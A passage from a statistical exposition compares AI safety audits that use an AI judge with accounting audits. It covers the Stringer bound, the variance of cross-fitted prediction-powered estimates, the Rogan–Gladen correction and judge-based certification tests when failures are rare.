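This is the plain prediction-powered estimate, with the books in place of the judge. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026, *No Free Lunch*) and Song and colleagues treat the two as the same estimator. The terms correspond as follows.

| Accounting audit | AI audit |
|---|---|
| Recorded amount of an account | Judge's label for an answer |
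| Amount the auditor finds on checking | Human label |
| Average recorded amount, known exactly | Judge's average over a million answers |
| Average of checked minus recorded amount in the sample | Rectifier |
| Account recorded too high (overstatement) | False alarm |
| Account recorded too low (understatement) | Missed failure |
| Estimate from the checked amounts alone | Human-only estimate |

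Someone auditing a company's assets mainly fears overstatements, while the AI auditor fears missed failures. These errors have opposite signs, but in both cases the dangerous ones are rare and the auditor needs an upper limit on them.

The books can improve precision far more than an AI judge does. In one set of customer accounts with few errors, the standard error was about 36% of the true total when the estimate used only the checked amounts, and about 0.1% with the difference estimator. The label gain is the square of the ratio of these standard errors, or roughly 130,000. Swinamer (1996), in *Statistical Methods in Auditing*, notes that auditors used the method extensively, partly because it is easy to apply.

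### When nearly every sampled account is correct

*Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a 1989 survey by a US National Research Council panel, traces recognition of the problem to Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, who told the American Statistical Association in 1963 that normal intervals were unsuitable when errors are rare. With an error-free sample, the difference estimator's interval has zero width, as it does in an AI audit without missed failures. Estimating the total from the checked amounts alone would not solve this, because two error-free samples would give different estimates, although an auditor should draw the same conclusion from both.

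Audit samples with few errors are common. In 55 audits of customer accounts that the panel's survey cites, the median error rate was 2.4%. At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain two or three errors on average. Researchers had picked those audits because they contained many errors, so ordinary audits may have fewer.

Two 1973 papers by Kaplan examined the statistics. According to the panel's annotated *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing*, Kaplan argued that auditors with small samples had to use the information in the books, but that the standard techniques assumed a homogeneous population. An audit population instead has a large group of correct accounts, with errors of exactly zero, and a small group with errors of many sizes.

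Kaplan also saw that this mixture makes the normal interval unreliable. The interval assumes that the estimate's distance from the truth, divided by its estimated standard error, follows a roughly bell-shaped curve. But a sample with few or small errors gives both a low estimate of the total error and a low standard error, so the interval is narrowest when the estimate is furthest below the truth.

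### The coverage study of 1975

Neter and Loebbecke measured the consequences in a study for the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. They started with the books of four real companies and planted errors at rates from 0.5% to 30%, modeled on those auditors had found there. From each population, they drew 600 samples of 100 accounts and 600 of 200. The next table gives the coverage of the difference estimator's intervals for samples of 100, as reproduced by Swinamer. The intervals should have contained the true total 95.4% of the time.

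| Population | Errors | 0.5% in error | 1% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight company, customer accounts | Small, both directions | 30.5% | 37.3% | 96.8% | 94.0% | 96.3% |
| Medium-size manufacturer, inventory | Large, both directions | 31.2% | 41.8% | 82.3% | 97.2% | 95.5% |
| Medium-size manufacturer, customer accounts | Moderate, overstatements only | 23.3% | 36.8% | 73.7% | 80.3% | 90.8% |
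| Large manufacturer, customer accounts | Large, overstatements only | 21.2% | 30.0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 74.8% |

Error-free samples explain much of the shortfall. At an error rate of 1%, about 37% of 100-item samples contain no errors, so coverage can be at most about 63%. The AI audit with one expected missed failure reached 63%, but the accounting audits reached only 30% to 42%.

The rest of the shortfall comes from the sizes of the errors. Suppose all errors are overstatements and the sample contains only one error. The estimated error per account is the size of that error divided by 100, and the standard error is about the same, so the upper end of the interval is about three times the estimate. With 1% of accounts in error, the true error per account is the average error size divided by 100. The interval reaches this value only if the error in the sample is at least about a third of the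 average size. When a few huge errors dominate the total, most errors are smaller than that.

In 1987 Frost and Tamura calculated how often the upper end of a 95% interval falls below the true total error, which should happen 2.5% of the time. They assumed that overstatements follow an exponential distribution, with many small errors and a few large ones. The panel's survey reproduces their results for samples of 50 to 800 and error rates of 1% to 16%. The next table groups these results by the expected number of errors in the sample.

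| Expected errors in the sample | How often the true error is above the interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 4 | 21% to 22% |
| 8 | 14% to 15% |
| 16 | about 10% |
| 128 | 4.5% |

Sample size hardly matters once the expected number of errors is fixed. A sample of 50 accounts with a 16% error rate and one of 800 accounts with a 1% error rate both have eight expected errors, and their intervals are almost equally unreliable. In the first row, about 37 of the 48 percentage points come from samples without errors and about 11 from samples whose only error was too small. The true error almost never fell below the interval, so nearly all the intervals that missed it were too low, which favored the company.

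### Attempts to repair the normal interval

Neter and Loebbecke also tested a weighted average that gave 90% of the weight to the difference estimator and 10% to the estimate from checked amounts alone, which is equivalent to setting λ to 0.9 in prediction-powered inference. At an error rate of 0.5%, this average raised coverage to between 82% and 94%, but in one population it increased the standard error from 0.1% of the total to 3.6%.

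This helped because correct accounts still have different amounts, so the estimated variance is never zero. In an AI audit, nearly all human labels are zeros, so the estimated variance can be zero. If the 2,000 labels in the running example included one caught failure and no missed ones, λ = 0.9 would give an interval of about 0.0004 to 0.0006, still well below the true rate of 0.001.

Estimating the weight from the sample did not help either. In 1979 Baker and Copeland tested a regression estimator, which sets the weight in much the same way as the tuned estimate, on the same four populations. They divided the accounts into groups by size before sampling. The *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing* reports that at low error rates, the regression estimator's intervals were even less reliable than the difference estimator's.

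### The Stringer bound

Stringer and Frederick Stephan of Princeton University developed a bound that does not use the normal approximation. It assumes that all errors are overstatements and that none exceeds the recorded amount.

The auditor samples individual dollars instead of accounts, so a $10,000 account is ten times as likely to come up as a $1,000 account. For each sampled dollar, the auditor checks the whole account it belongs to and records the account's taint, which is the error as a share of the recorded amount. A correct account has a taint of 0, and an account that should not exist has a taint of 1. The average taint over all dollars is the overstated share of the recorded total.

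Let u(k) be the exact binomial upper limit on an error rate after k errors in n sampled dollars. If the sample contains taints z₁, z₂ and so on, ordered from the largest down, the bound on the overstated share is:

Stringer bound = u(0) + [u(1) − u(0)]z₁ + [u(2) − u(1)]z₂ + …

The first term allows for errors outside the sample and treats each one as a 100% misstatement. Each error in the sample then raises the limit in proportion to its taint. Many practitioners use Poisson limits instead of binomial ones, which gives almost the same result.

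Suppose a company records $1 million in customer accounts, and the auditor samples 100 dollars and finds no errors. The 95% bound is:

u(0) = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295

The overstatement could therefore be up to about $29,500. The normal interval would put it at exactly zero.

Now suppose one sampled dollar belongs to an account recorded at $400 that should be $300, a taint of 0.25. Since u(1) is 0.0466, the bound becomes:

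0.0295 + 0.25 × (0.0466 − 0.0295) = 0.0338

That gives an upper limit of $33,800. The best estimate of the overstatement is only $2,500, and a one-sided normal limit would be about $6,600. An auditor who could tolerate an overstatement of up to $30,000 could accept the error-free sample, but would need to do more checking after a single partial error.

When every taint is 1, the steps for m errors add up to u(m), the exact binomial bound. The combined bound in the previous section, which adds an exact limit on missed failures to the judge's flag rate, is therefore the Stringer bound applied to the judge's misses.

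### How conservative the bound is

In many simulations, the Stringer bound's coverage has been at least as high as stated, and often higher. But according to the panel's survey, the bound may greatly overstate the total error when errors are small, leading the auditor to demand more sampling or changes to accounts that are close to correct.

Other methods suggest how much lower a bound could be. *A Combined Bound for Errors in Auditing Based on Hoeffding's Inequality* describes one that remained reliable in tests with samples of 120. This combined bound averaged 13% below the Stringer bound in simulated populations and 24% below it in real ones. The multinomial bound, which models the taints in one-cent steps, is 0.0299 in the example with one error. With a second error, of 40%, it is 0.0315, compared with 0.0401 for the Stringer bound. The multinomial bound's coverage in simulations was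 close to 95%, but the panel says its true confidence level is unknown.

When the sample contains no errors, a bound much lower than Stringer's requires outside assumptions. Cox and Snell's Bayesian bound, with a prior belief that the average taint is about 40%, is then 0.0118, less than half of Stringer's 0.0295. If 2% of the dollars were entirely overstated, about 13% of samples would contain no errors, and the Bayesian bound would be too low for all of them. An AI auditor who assumes a catch rate without measuring it takes a similar risk.

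### What is known about its validity

The Stringer bound came into wide use without a proof that it works. *Modified Stringer bounds* (Pap and van Zuijlen, 2000) summarizes later results. As the sample grows, the coverage of a 95% bound approaches Φ(1.645r), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r depends on how the taints are distributed. Since r is never below 1, the limiting coverage is at least 95%. If all errors have the same taint, r is 1. If errors are rare and their taints are spread evenly between 0 and 1, r is about 1.15 and coverage is about 97%. At confidence levels below 50%, which would be of little use to an auditor, coverage can fall below the stated level.

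For small samples, the proof of the Stringer bound covers only all-or-nothing errors. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) still listed it among bounds that perform well in practice but have no general proof at the usual confidence levels.

Pap and van Zuijlen describe a simple way to get a guarantee anyway, the "my dollar right or wrong" method. The auditor counts a 25% error as a total error with probability 0.25 and as no error otherwise, then applies the exact binomial bound to the count. The bound is valid at any sample size. In the example, it would be 0.0466 a quarter of the time and 0.0295 otherwise, for an average of 0.0338, the same as Stringer's. But chance may decide whether the accounts pass.

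In 2005, Gaffke proposed a rival bound that avoids that drawback. It adds one imaginary 100% error to the sample, gives the observations random weights that sum to 1, and takes the 95th percentile of the weighted average. Vlassis and Thomas proved in 2026 that the method is valid, according to *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026). For the sample with one 25% error, Gaffke's bound is 0.0323, about 4% below the Stringer bound.

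Gaffke's interval would not improve the AI audit. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) shows that it reduces to the Clopper–Pearson interval when every measurement is 0 or 1.

### Where the comparison fails

Accounting errors vary in size, while a missed failure always counts as 1. This makes the AI audit simpler in one respect, since no single missed failure can outweigh all the others and the exact bound is known to be valid. But the auditor cannot lower the bound by finding that the errors are small, because each missed failure in the sample raises it by a full step.

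Accountants can also focus their checks on accounts where a large overstatement is possible, because they know every recorded amount in advance. This does not make the normal interval reliable. When Neter and Loebbecke gave larger accounts a higher chance of selection, the interval's coverage in the medium-size manufacturer's customer accounts was only 5.2% at an error rate of 0.5%. Combined with the Stringer bound, however, this way of selecting accounts concentrates the checks on those that hold most of the money.

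Every answer in an AI audit counts equally toward the failure rate, and the closest thing to a recorded amount is the judge's label. Sampling in proportion to that label would select only flagged answers, so it would never find the failures the judge missed, which are labelled 0. Dollar sampling likewise can't select accounts recorded at zero, which is why the panel's survey says auditors should examine them separately. An AI auditor can still sample flagged answers more heavily, but must reserve some human labels for answers the judge passed.

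## The AlphaFold experiment and the cost of learning how far to trust the judge

The tuned gains calculated so far assume that the auditors know the best weight λ for the judge. In practice they have to estimate it from their own sample, as Baker and Copeland's regression estimator did with company accounts. Mani and colleagues worked out exactly how much precision this loses, and found that with few human labels, tuning can give a worse estimate than ignoring the judge.

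### Using the same labels twice

When verdicts are plentiful, the best λ is the covariance of the human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels. The auditors can compute the variance almost exactly from a million verdicts. But estimating the covariance requires answers with both labels, so they must use the same 2,000 answers from which they estimate the failure rate.

Using these labels twice biases the estimate. If the sample contains unusually many caught failures, the estimated covariance is too high, and so is λ. The judge's flag rate is also higher in the sample than in the million verdicts, and the tuned estimate subtracts too large a multiple of this difference. Mani and colleagues give an exact formula for the bias, which is about −precision/n for rare yes-or-no labels. With no false alarms and 2,000 labels, the bias is −0.0005, so the estimate averages half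 the true failure rate of 0.001. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the estimate is about 2% too low on average.

In the invented sample from the first section, the judge flagged two of the three failures, but a typical sample would contain only one flagged failure. The estimated λ is therefore 2 instead of 1. This makes the tuned estimate 0.0015 + 2 × (0.0005 − 0.001) = 0.0005, while the plain estimate was 0.001, the correct value.

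Cross-fitting removes the bias by using separate labels for the two jobs:

1. Split the 2,000 human-labelled answers at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Estimate λ from the labels in A.
3. Use this λ to compute the tuned estimate from the labels in B and the judge's million verdicts.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

Each λ is now independent of the labels it is applied to, but it comes from only 1,000 labels.

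### The four terms of the exact variance

Survey statisticians had long relied on approximations for the variance of such estimates. Mani and colleagues cite a 2020 textbook that says an accurate calculation is impossible. They managed one by treating the judge as fixed and the number of verdicts as unlimited, so that the judge's flag rate p is known. For yes-or-no labels, with s as the covariance of the human and judge labels, their result is:

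cross-fitted variance = θ(1 − θ)/n − s²/[np(1 − p)] + E/[np(1 − p)] + 2s²(1 − 2p)²/[n²p²(1 − p)²]

The terms, in order, are:

- **Human-only variance:** the variance without the judge.
- **Gain:** the reduction from using the judge at the best λ.
- **Learning loss:** the cost of estimating the covariance. E is the expected squared error of that estimate when it comes from n/2 labels.
- **Link between the halves:** extra variance because the two results that the auditors average are not independent. Each half supplies the λ for the other, so their errors tend to go in the same direction.

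The learning loss and the link shrink as 1/n², while the human-only variance and the gain shrink as 1/n, so the 2023 guarantee holds in large samples. In small samples, cross-fitted tuning is certain to do worse than human labels alone if E is larger than s², that is, if the typical error in the covariance is larger than the covariance itself.

If the judge's labels are unrelated to the human labels, they provide no gain, and the variance is the human-only variance times 1 + 2/(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. This is an increase of 11% with 20 human labels and 0.1% with 2,000.

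### The 1/√n rule

The formula becomes much simpler when human and judge scores both follow bell curves, because the link between the halves disappears. Tuning then reduces the variance only if the correlation ρ between the scores is large enough:

- without splitting the sample: |ρ| > 1/√(n − 2)
- with cross-fitting: |ρ| > 1/√(n/2 − 2)

Simulation researchers had derived an equivalent result for the unsplit case in 1981. For a general audience, Mani and colleagues simplify it to a rule of thumb that the correlation should be at least 1/√n. With 100 labels, the exact thresholds are 0.10 without splitting and 0.14 with cross-fitting.

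With 2,000 labels, the cross-fitting threshold is 0.03. In the running example, the judge's correlation with the human labels is 0.71 without false alarms and 0.15 with them, both well above the threshold. But labels that are nearly all zeros are far from a bell curve, and the exact formula gives a different answer for them.

### What happened with AlphaFold's predictions

AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts protein structures. Angelopoulos and colleagues had used a dataset of 10,802 observations, each recording whether part of a protein is "intrinsically disordered", meaning that it has no fixed shape, and a prediction based on AlphaFold. Mani and colleagues used the same data to test tuning with fewer than 50 labels. For each setting, they drew a small labelled sample 50,000 times, each time treating the remaining observations as unlabelled and comparing the resulting estimate with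 the average over the full dataset.

The predictions correlated well with the true labels, at 0.81. Even so, cross-fitted tuning beat human labels alone only with 20 or more labels, and unsplit tuning only with 10 or more. The bell-curve rule predicts thresholds of about 8 and 4. The researchers also replaced the predictions with artificial ones of varying quality. Some were worse than human labels alone at first and overtook them as the sample grew, some only closed the gap, and some were better from the start. Results on the galaxy images described earlier were similar, with thresholds of 12 and 6 labels for the original predictions.

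Unsplit tuning usually had the smaller error of the two methods, but its intervals were too narrow. With 20 labels, they contained the true value 87% of the time, substantially less often than the cross-fitted or human-only intervals. When the researchers lowered the correlation to 0.48, the cross-fitted intervals widened enough to match the human-only coverage, but the unsplit intervals still fell short.

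They also proved why this happens. A standard way to estimate the variance of the unsplit estimate is to treat λ as if it had been fixed in advance. This gives:

estimated variance = (1/n) × [sample variance of human labels − (sample covariance)²/(variance of judge labels)]

The subtracted term can't be negative, so the result never exceeds the human-only estimate, and it is lower whenever the sample covariance isn't zero. An auditor who compared the two intervals would therefore see a narrower one after tuning, even when tuning had made the estimate worse. The claim that tuned intervals "always improve" is misleading in small samples, where a narrower interval can simply be overconfident.

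Rare failures make this worse. In the invented sample with three failures, the formula gives an impossible negative variance. For the judge without false alarms, this would happen in about one audit in five. A second common formula, which uses the judge's variance within the labelled sample, avoids negative values, but it also gives a figure below the human-only one unless the judge's labels vary at least twice as much in that sample as they do overall.

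### Applying the formula to rare failures

None of these experiments involved an outcome as rare as one in a thousand, but the exact formula also covers that case. The steps below approximate the formula by dropping terms that are negligible when failures and flags are both rare.

The product of an answer's human and judge labels is 1 if the answer is a caught failure and 0 otherwise. The covariance estimated from half the sample is therefore close to the number of caught failures in that half, divided by n/2. That count averages (n/2)θc, and its variance is about the same as its average. Dividing the variance by (n/2)² gives:

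E ≈ 2θc/n

The true covariance s is about θc, so the last three terms of the variance become:

- gain ≈ θ²c²/(np)
- learning loss ≈ 2θc/(n²p)
- link between the halves ≈ 2θ²c²/(n²p²)

The next table shows each variance divided by the human-only variance, θ/n, with θc/p replaced by the judge's precision. It uses the running example, with θ = 0.001, c = 0.5 and 2,000 labels.

| Term | As a share of human-only variance | No false alarms | 1% false alarms |
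|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only variance | 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Gain | −c × precision | −0.50 | −0.024 |
| Learning loss | 2 × precision/(nθ) | +1.00 | +0.048 |
| Link between the halves | 2 × precision²/(nθ) | +1.00 | +0.002 |
| Total | | 2.50 | 1.026 |

With no false alarms, cross-fitted tuning has about 2.5 times the variance of human labels alone, so the 2,000 labels give only the precision of about 800. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the variance is about 3% higher than without the judge. The exact formula gives nearly the same totals.

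The better judge does more harm because its best weight, λ, is larger. With no false alarms, each half of the sample averages 0.5 caught failures, and each one the reviewers find adds 2 to the estimated λ. The best λ is about 1, but the estimate is 0 in 61% of half-samples, 2 in 30%, and 4 or more in 9%. With false alarms, each caught failure adds only about 0.1, so a wrong λ does little harm.

Even if the judge caught every failure and raised no false alarms, the variance would still be about twice the human-only figure, although the plain estimate would have almost no error. The extra variance comes from having to learn from two failures that the judge deserves full weight.

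### How many caught failures tuning needs

Tuning breaks even when the gain equals the learning loss plus the link between the halves:

c × precision = 2 × precision × (1 + precision)/(nθ)

Multiplying both sides by nθ and dividing by precision gives:

nθc = 2 × (1 + precision)

The left side is the expected number of caught failures in the whole labelled sample, so cross-fitted tuning needs about four when the judge raises no false alarms and about two when most flags are false. The next table shows how the variance changes as auditors add human labels.

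| Human labels | Expected caught failures | Variance relative to human-only, no false alarms | Variance relative to human-only, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.03 |
| 4,000 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 8,000 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| Best λ already known | any | 0.5 | 0.98 |

With 20,000 labels and no false alarms, the judge reduces the variance by about 30%, out of a possible 50%. With a 1% false-alarm rate, tuning starts to help with fewer labels, but the judge can reduce the variance by almost nothing, even with more labels.

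The 1/√n rule fails here because n includes every label, and nearly all the labels are zeros that provide very little information about the covariance. An auditor could have thousands of labels but only one caught failure from which to learn about the judge.

### Limiting the weight

The figure of 2.5 applies to the formula as written, which allows λ to be any number. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that estimating an average requires no limit on λ. But the public software for the method restricts λ to between 0 and 1, according to *Regression for the Mean* (Eyre and Madras, 2024).

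In the running example, with no false alarms and the same approximations, capping λ at 1 lowers the cross-fitted variance from 2.5 times the human-only figure to about 0.9 times. If the auditors also skip the sample splitting, the average squared error falls to about 0.7 times the human-only figure, but the estimate is then about 18% too low on average, which is the dangerous direction for a safety audit. The cap works well here because the best λ is about 1. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the estimated λ almost never reaches 1, so the cap has almost no effect. The cap also doesn't prevent the interval from collapsing when the sample contains no missed failure.

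Eyre and Madras found the same weakness in real evaluation data. They used more than 50,000 prompts and answers from several language models, which humans had labelled for whether the model refused to answer. For each test, they drew a small labelled sample and 1,000 answers with only automated labels. Tuning reduced the average error by roughly 30% for some models but increased it by up to 20% for others. In the two cases they compared closely, the automated labels varied twice as much where tuning succeeded as where it failed. They suspect that low variation is the cause, because λ is a covariance divided by the variance of the automated labels. That variance is very small when a judge rarely flags anything, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the covariance.

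Their remedy, ridge regression, adds a positive number α to the divisor, which pulls λ toward zero. In the cases where ordinary tuning did worse than human labels alone, ridge regression did about 10% better than human labels alone. In the running example without false alarms, an α of four times the judge's variance would cut every estimated λ to a fifth of its value and lower the cross-fitted variance to about 0.9 times the human-only variance. But the best α depends on how good the judge is. Eyre and Madras choose it by cross-validation, which tests different values on held-out labels, but the auditors would have only about one caught failure to test them on.

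Another option is to fix λ before seeing any labels, which avoids both the bias and the learning loss. For rare failures and plentiful verdicts, the variance relative to human labels alone is then about:

1 − 2λc + λ²c/precision

This is below 1 whenever λ is less than twice the judge's precision. An auditor confident that at least a quarter of the flags were right could set λ to 0.5 and be fairly sure of an improvement. With c = 0.5 and no false alarms, the label gain would be 1.6, compared with 2 at the best λ. But with a 1% false-alarm rate, the variance would be about three times the human-only figure. Fixing λ therefore makes sense only if the auditors have evidence about the judge's precision from another source.

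### When tuning is still worth using

Mani and colleagues consider the required correlation "not impossibly high" and don't conclude that people should abandon the method. They offer their formula as a planning tool. For yes-or-no labels, the user enters a plausible range for three quantities: the judge's flag rate, the share of its flags that are right, and the share of its passes that are right. The formula shows whether human labels alone, the plain estimate or the tuned estimate has the lowest variance. In their example, no method is best across the whole plausible range with 20 labels, but the tuned estimate is best throughout with 50.

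The same approach works for rare failures, although the sample sizes are much larger. Suppose a developer expects a failure rate of about one in 1,000 and expects the judge to catch half of the failures with no false alarms. Cross-fitted tuning would break even at about 8,000 human labels and achieve half the possible reduction in variance at about 16,000. If the failure rate were one in 10,000, both numbers would be ten times as large.

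## Certification tests that estimate the judge's error rates

Prediction-powered estimates need no assumptions about the judge's catch rate or false-alarm rate. This makes them robust, but it also limits how much a million verdicts can help, because the auditors have to allow for a judge that misses every failure. Other methods estimate the judge's error rates and use them to convert its flag rate into a failure rate.

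Suppose the auditors somehow knew that the judge catches at least a share c₀ of all failures. Since the caught part of the failure rate, θc, can't exceed the flag rate p, it follows that:

θ ≤ p/c₀

In the running example without false alarms, the million verdicts give a 95% upper limit of about 0.00054 for the flag rate. If the auditors knew the judge caught at least half of all failures, they could conclude the failure rate was below 0.0011. The exact binomial bound from the 2,000 human labels averages about 0.0031. Even knowing that the judge catches one failure in five would lower the limit to 0.0027.

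If the judge flagged nothing, the limit would be about 3/(c₀N), so it would keep falling as verdicts accumulated instead of stopping at about 3/n.

If the judge also flags 1% of good answers, p/c₀ is about 0.021 at c₀ = 0.5, which is useless. The auditors would then have to subtract the false alarms, which requires knowing the false-alarm rate as well.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the formula for the flag rate, p = θc + (1 − θ)f, for the failure rate gives:

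θ = (p − f)/(c − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease surveys that relied on imperfect screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges. In the running example with a 1% false-alarm rate, the correction gives (0.01049 − 0.01)/(0.5 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the true rate.

In practice the auditors have to estimate c and f, and the formula divides by the difference between them. If c − f is 0.1, an error of 0.001 in the numerator becomes an error of 0.01 in the failure rate. If c equals f, the judge flags failures and good answers equally often, and its flag rate contains no information about θ. The large-sample variance shows the same problem:

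variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/N + θ²c(1 − c)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/n₀] / (c − f)²

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and good answers among the human labels, about 2 and 1,998 in the example. Collecting more verdicts from the judge shrinks only the first term. Without false alarms, the standard error is 0.0007, the same as from human labels alone. False alarms raise it to 0.0046, more than six times as large. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues prove that even the plain prediction-powered estimate has a lower variance than this one in large samples.

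The large-sample formula is also too optimistic with so few failures. The next table shows the correction's results when the judge raises no false alarms.

| Failures in the human-labelled sample | Share of audits | Estimated catch rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | Undefined | None |
| Only missed ones | 23% | 0 | None (division by zero) |
| Only caught ones | 23% | 1 | 0.0005 |
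| Both kinds | 40% | Between 0 and 1 | Above 0.0005 |

In more than a third of audits, the correction gives no estimate. In another 23%, the judge appears perfect and the estimate is half the true rate. Lee and colleagues reduce this problem by adding one imaginary caught failure and one imaginary missed failure to the counts when they calculate their interval. The interval's coverage was close to 95% in their simulations, but those had 100 labelled failures.

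### A test for certifying a failure rate

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the same relationship into a certification test. The developer chooses a threshold τ, and the model passes only if the evidence shows that its failure rate is below τ. The test aims to pass a model that fails at rate τ or higher no more than 5% of the time. It has four steps:

1. Human reviewers and the judge label the same n answers. The auditors estimate c from the failures among them and f from the good answers.
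2. The auditors translate the threshold into a flag rate, τ′ = f + (c − f)τ. This is how often the judge would flag answers if the model failed at exactly rate τ.
3. They lower the translated threshold to allow for chance: cut-off = τ′ − 1.645 × √[τ′(1 − τ′)/N + τ²c(1 − c)/n₁ + (1 − τ)²f(1 − f)/n₀].
4. They certify the model if the judge's flag rate on the N judge-only answers is below the cut-off.

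Suppose the developer wants to certify a failure rate below 0.002, twice the true rate. The reviewers find two failures, one of which the judge caught, and no false alarms. The translated threshold is 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001, and the allowance for chance is 0.00116. Subtracting the allowance gives a cut-off of −0.00016, and no flag rate can be below that. With these review results, the cut-off is negative at every threshold, even 100%.

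Feng and colleagues compare their test with an "oracle" that uses the judge's true error rates. In this example, the oracle's cut-off would be 0.00095. The judge's flag rate is about 0.0005, so the oracle would certify the model almost every time. About 20,000 verdicts would be enough for an 80% chance of certification. Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, about 275,000 would be enough if the auditors knew that rate exactly.

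This difference is the oracle gap. Feng and colleagues prove that as verdicts accumulate, the chance of rejecting a safe model approaches zero for the oracle but not for the practical test, because the human labels leave c and f uncertain. In their simulations with a threshold of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts, every practical method did worse than the oracle.

Prediction-powered tests also usually did better than the new test. Feng and colleagues accept this loss of power because their method gives explicit estimates of the judge's error rates, which developers can use to choose between judges.

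### How good the judge must be

The same paper derives the condition under which the test is more likely than human labels alone to certify a safe model, given plentiful verdicts and a large labelled sample:

(c − f)² > [τ²c(1 − c)/θ + (1 − τ)²f(1 − f)/(1 − θ)] / [θ(1 − θ)]

When failures are rare and the judge raises no false alarms, this depends almost entirely on the catch rate and on r, the ratio of the threshold to the true failure rate:

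c > r²/(1 + r²)

| Threshold divided by true failure rate | Catch rate needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.96 |

A higher threshold τ requires a better judge because the test multiplies any error in the estimated catch rate by τ. Certifying a threshold of twice the true failure rate requires a judge that catches more than about 80% of failures, and the judge in the running example catches too few.

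These figures are slightly too strict for small samples. The proof computes the human-only test's variance at the true failure rate, but the paper defines that test using the larger variance at the threshold.

With a 1% false-alarm rate, no judge meets the condition at θ = 0.001 and τ = 0.002. The left side of the condition is at most 0.98, even if the judge catches every failure, while the right side is at least 9.9. To meet the condition, a judge that caught every failure would need a false-alarm rate below about one in 1,000, and one that caught 90% would need a rate below about one in 2,200.

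### A guarantee that depends on two failures

Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong certification is at most 5% plus terms proportional to 1/√N, 1/√n₁ and 1/√n₀, with unspecified constants. They describe this error control as valid in finite samples, but this audit has only about 2 labelled failures (n₁), so 1/√n₁ is about 0.7. The theorem therefore provides no useful limit here, even with 2,000 human labels and a million verdicts.

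Two failures also give a very imprecise estimate of the catch rate, c. If the judge caught one of them, the exact 95% interval for c runs from about 0.013 to 0.987. Dividing the flag rate of 0.0005 by those values gives failure rates from about 0.04 down to 0.0005.

The error rate can be far above 5% in practice. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at 0.001, the true failure rate, so that the model should pass at most 5% of the time. In 23% of audits, the judge catches every labelled failure, so the estimated catch rate is 1 and its estimated variance is zero. The cut-off is then about 0.00095, well above the flag rate, so the model passes. In nearly all of these audits, it would also pass at a threshold of 0.0006.

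When the reviewers find no failures, the auditors can't estimate the judge's catch rate, so they can't run the test. Yet these are the only audits in which the auditors could certify a failure rate below 0.002 from 2,000 human labels alone.

More random labels would solve the problem, but they would also make the judge less necessary. To show with 95% confidence that a judge with a true catch rate of 50% catches at least 40% of failures, auditors would need about 75 labelled failures, or about 75,000 random labels. Combining that 40% bound with the judge's million verdicts would give an upper limit of about 0.0013 on the failure rate. The 75,000 labels alone would give a limit of about 0.0012. For a judge this weak, modelling its errors helps only if auditors can find labelled failures with less effort than random sampling takes.

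### Experiments on toxic comments and unsafe answers

Feng and colleagues tested their method on three public datasets with human labels. On two of them, Jigsaw (a collection of toxic comments) and a collection of offensive tweets, they estimated how often small language models misclassified the text. On the third, SafeRLHF, they estimated how often Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot, gave unsafe answers. The judges were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers repeated each test 1,000 times on new random samples and varied the threshold from 1% to 99%.

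The tests generally kept wrong certifications to about 5%. With reliable judges, the new test certified safe models considerably more often than a test using human labels alone. Prediction-powered tests usually did better than the new test, especially with poor judges, but none matched the oracle.

Failures in these experiments were far more common than one in a thousand. The classifier was wrong on 41% of the examples from the tweet dataset, so a sample of 25 human labels would contain about ten failures. An audit at θ = 0.001 would need 10,000 labels to find that many.

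In one of those examples, a bad estimate of the judge's error rate led to a wrong certification. In a sample of 25 tweets, the judge appeared to flag 53% of the classifier's correct decisions, although three other samples put that false-alarm rate between 0 and 16%. Using the 53% estimate, the auditors would have expected the judge to flag 67% of decisions if the classifier's error rate were at the failure threshold of 30%. The judge flagged only 45%, so the classifier passed despite its true error rate of 41%. Overestimating the false-alarm rate is dangerous because auditors then mistake real failures for false alarms.

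The authors acknowledge that their normal approximations may lose precision when failures are rare or when there are fewer than five human labels. They suggest using exact binomial bounds in future versions. Exact bounds would make the test more trustworthy, but the interval for c would still run from 0.01 to 0.99.

They also tried restricting the estimated error rates to a range the user considers plausible. This reduced wrong rejections, particularly with fewer than 50 human labels. But they warn that the test may pass too many unsafe models if the true error rates fall outside that range.

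### Constrained maximum likelihood

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to estimate the failure rate. Maximum likelihood chooses the values of θ, c and f that make the observed labels most probable. The paper restricts c and f to chosen intervals, which lowers the variance but introduces bias if the intervals are wrong.

Their theory covers the extreme case in which the user fixes both error rates. If the fixed values are correct, the variance is:

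variance ≈ [θ(1 − θ)/n] / [1 + (N/n)ρ²]

The label gain is therefore 1 + (N/n)ρ², which grows without limit as the number of verdicts increases. The next table compares the large-sample gains in the running example.

| Method | No false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, with estimated error rates | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Tuned estimate at its best weight | 2.0 | 1.02 |
| Maximum likelihood, with known error rates | 251 | 12.6 |

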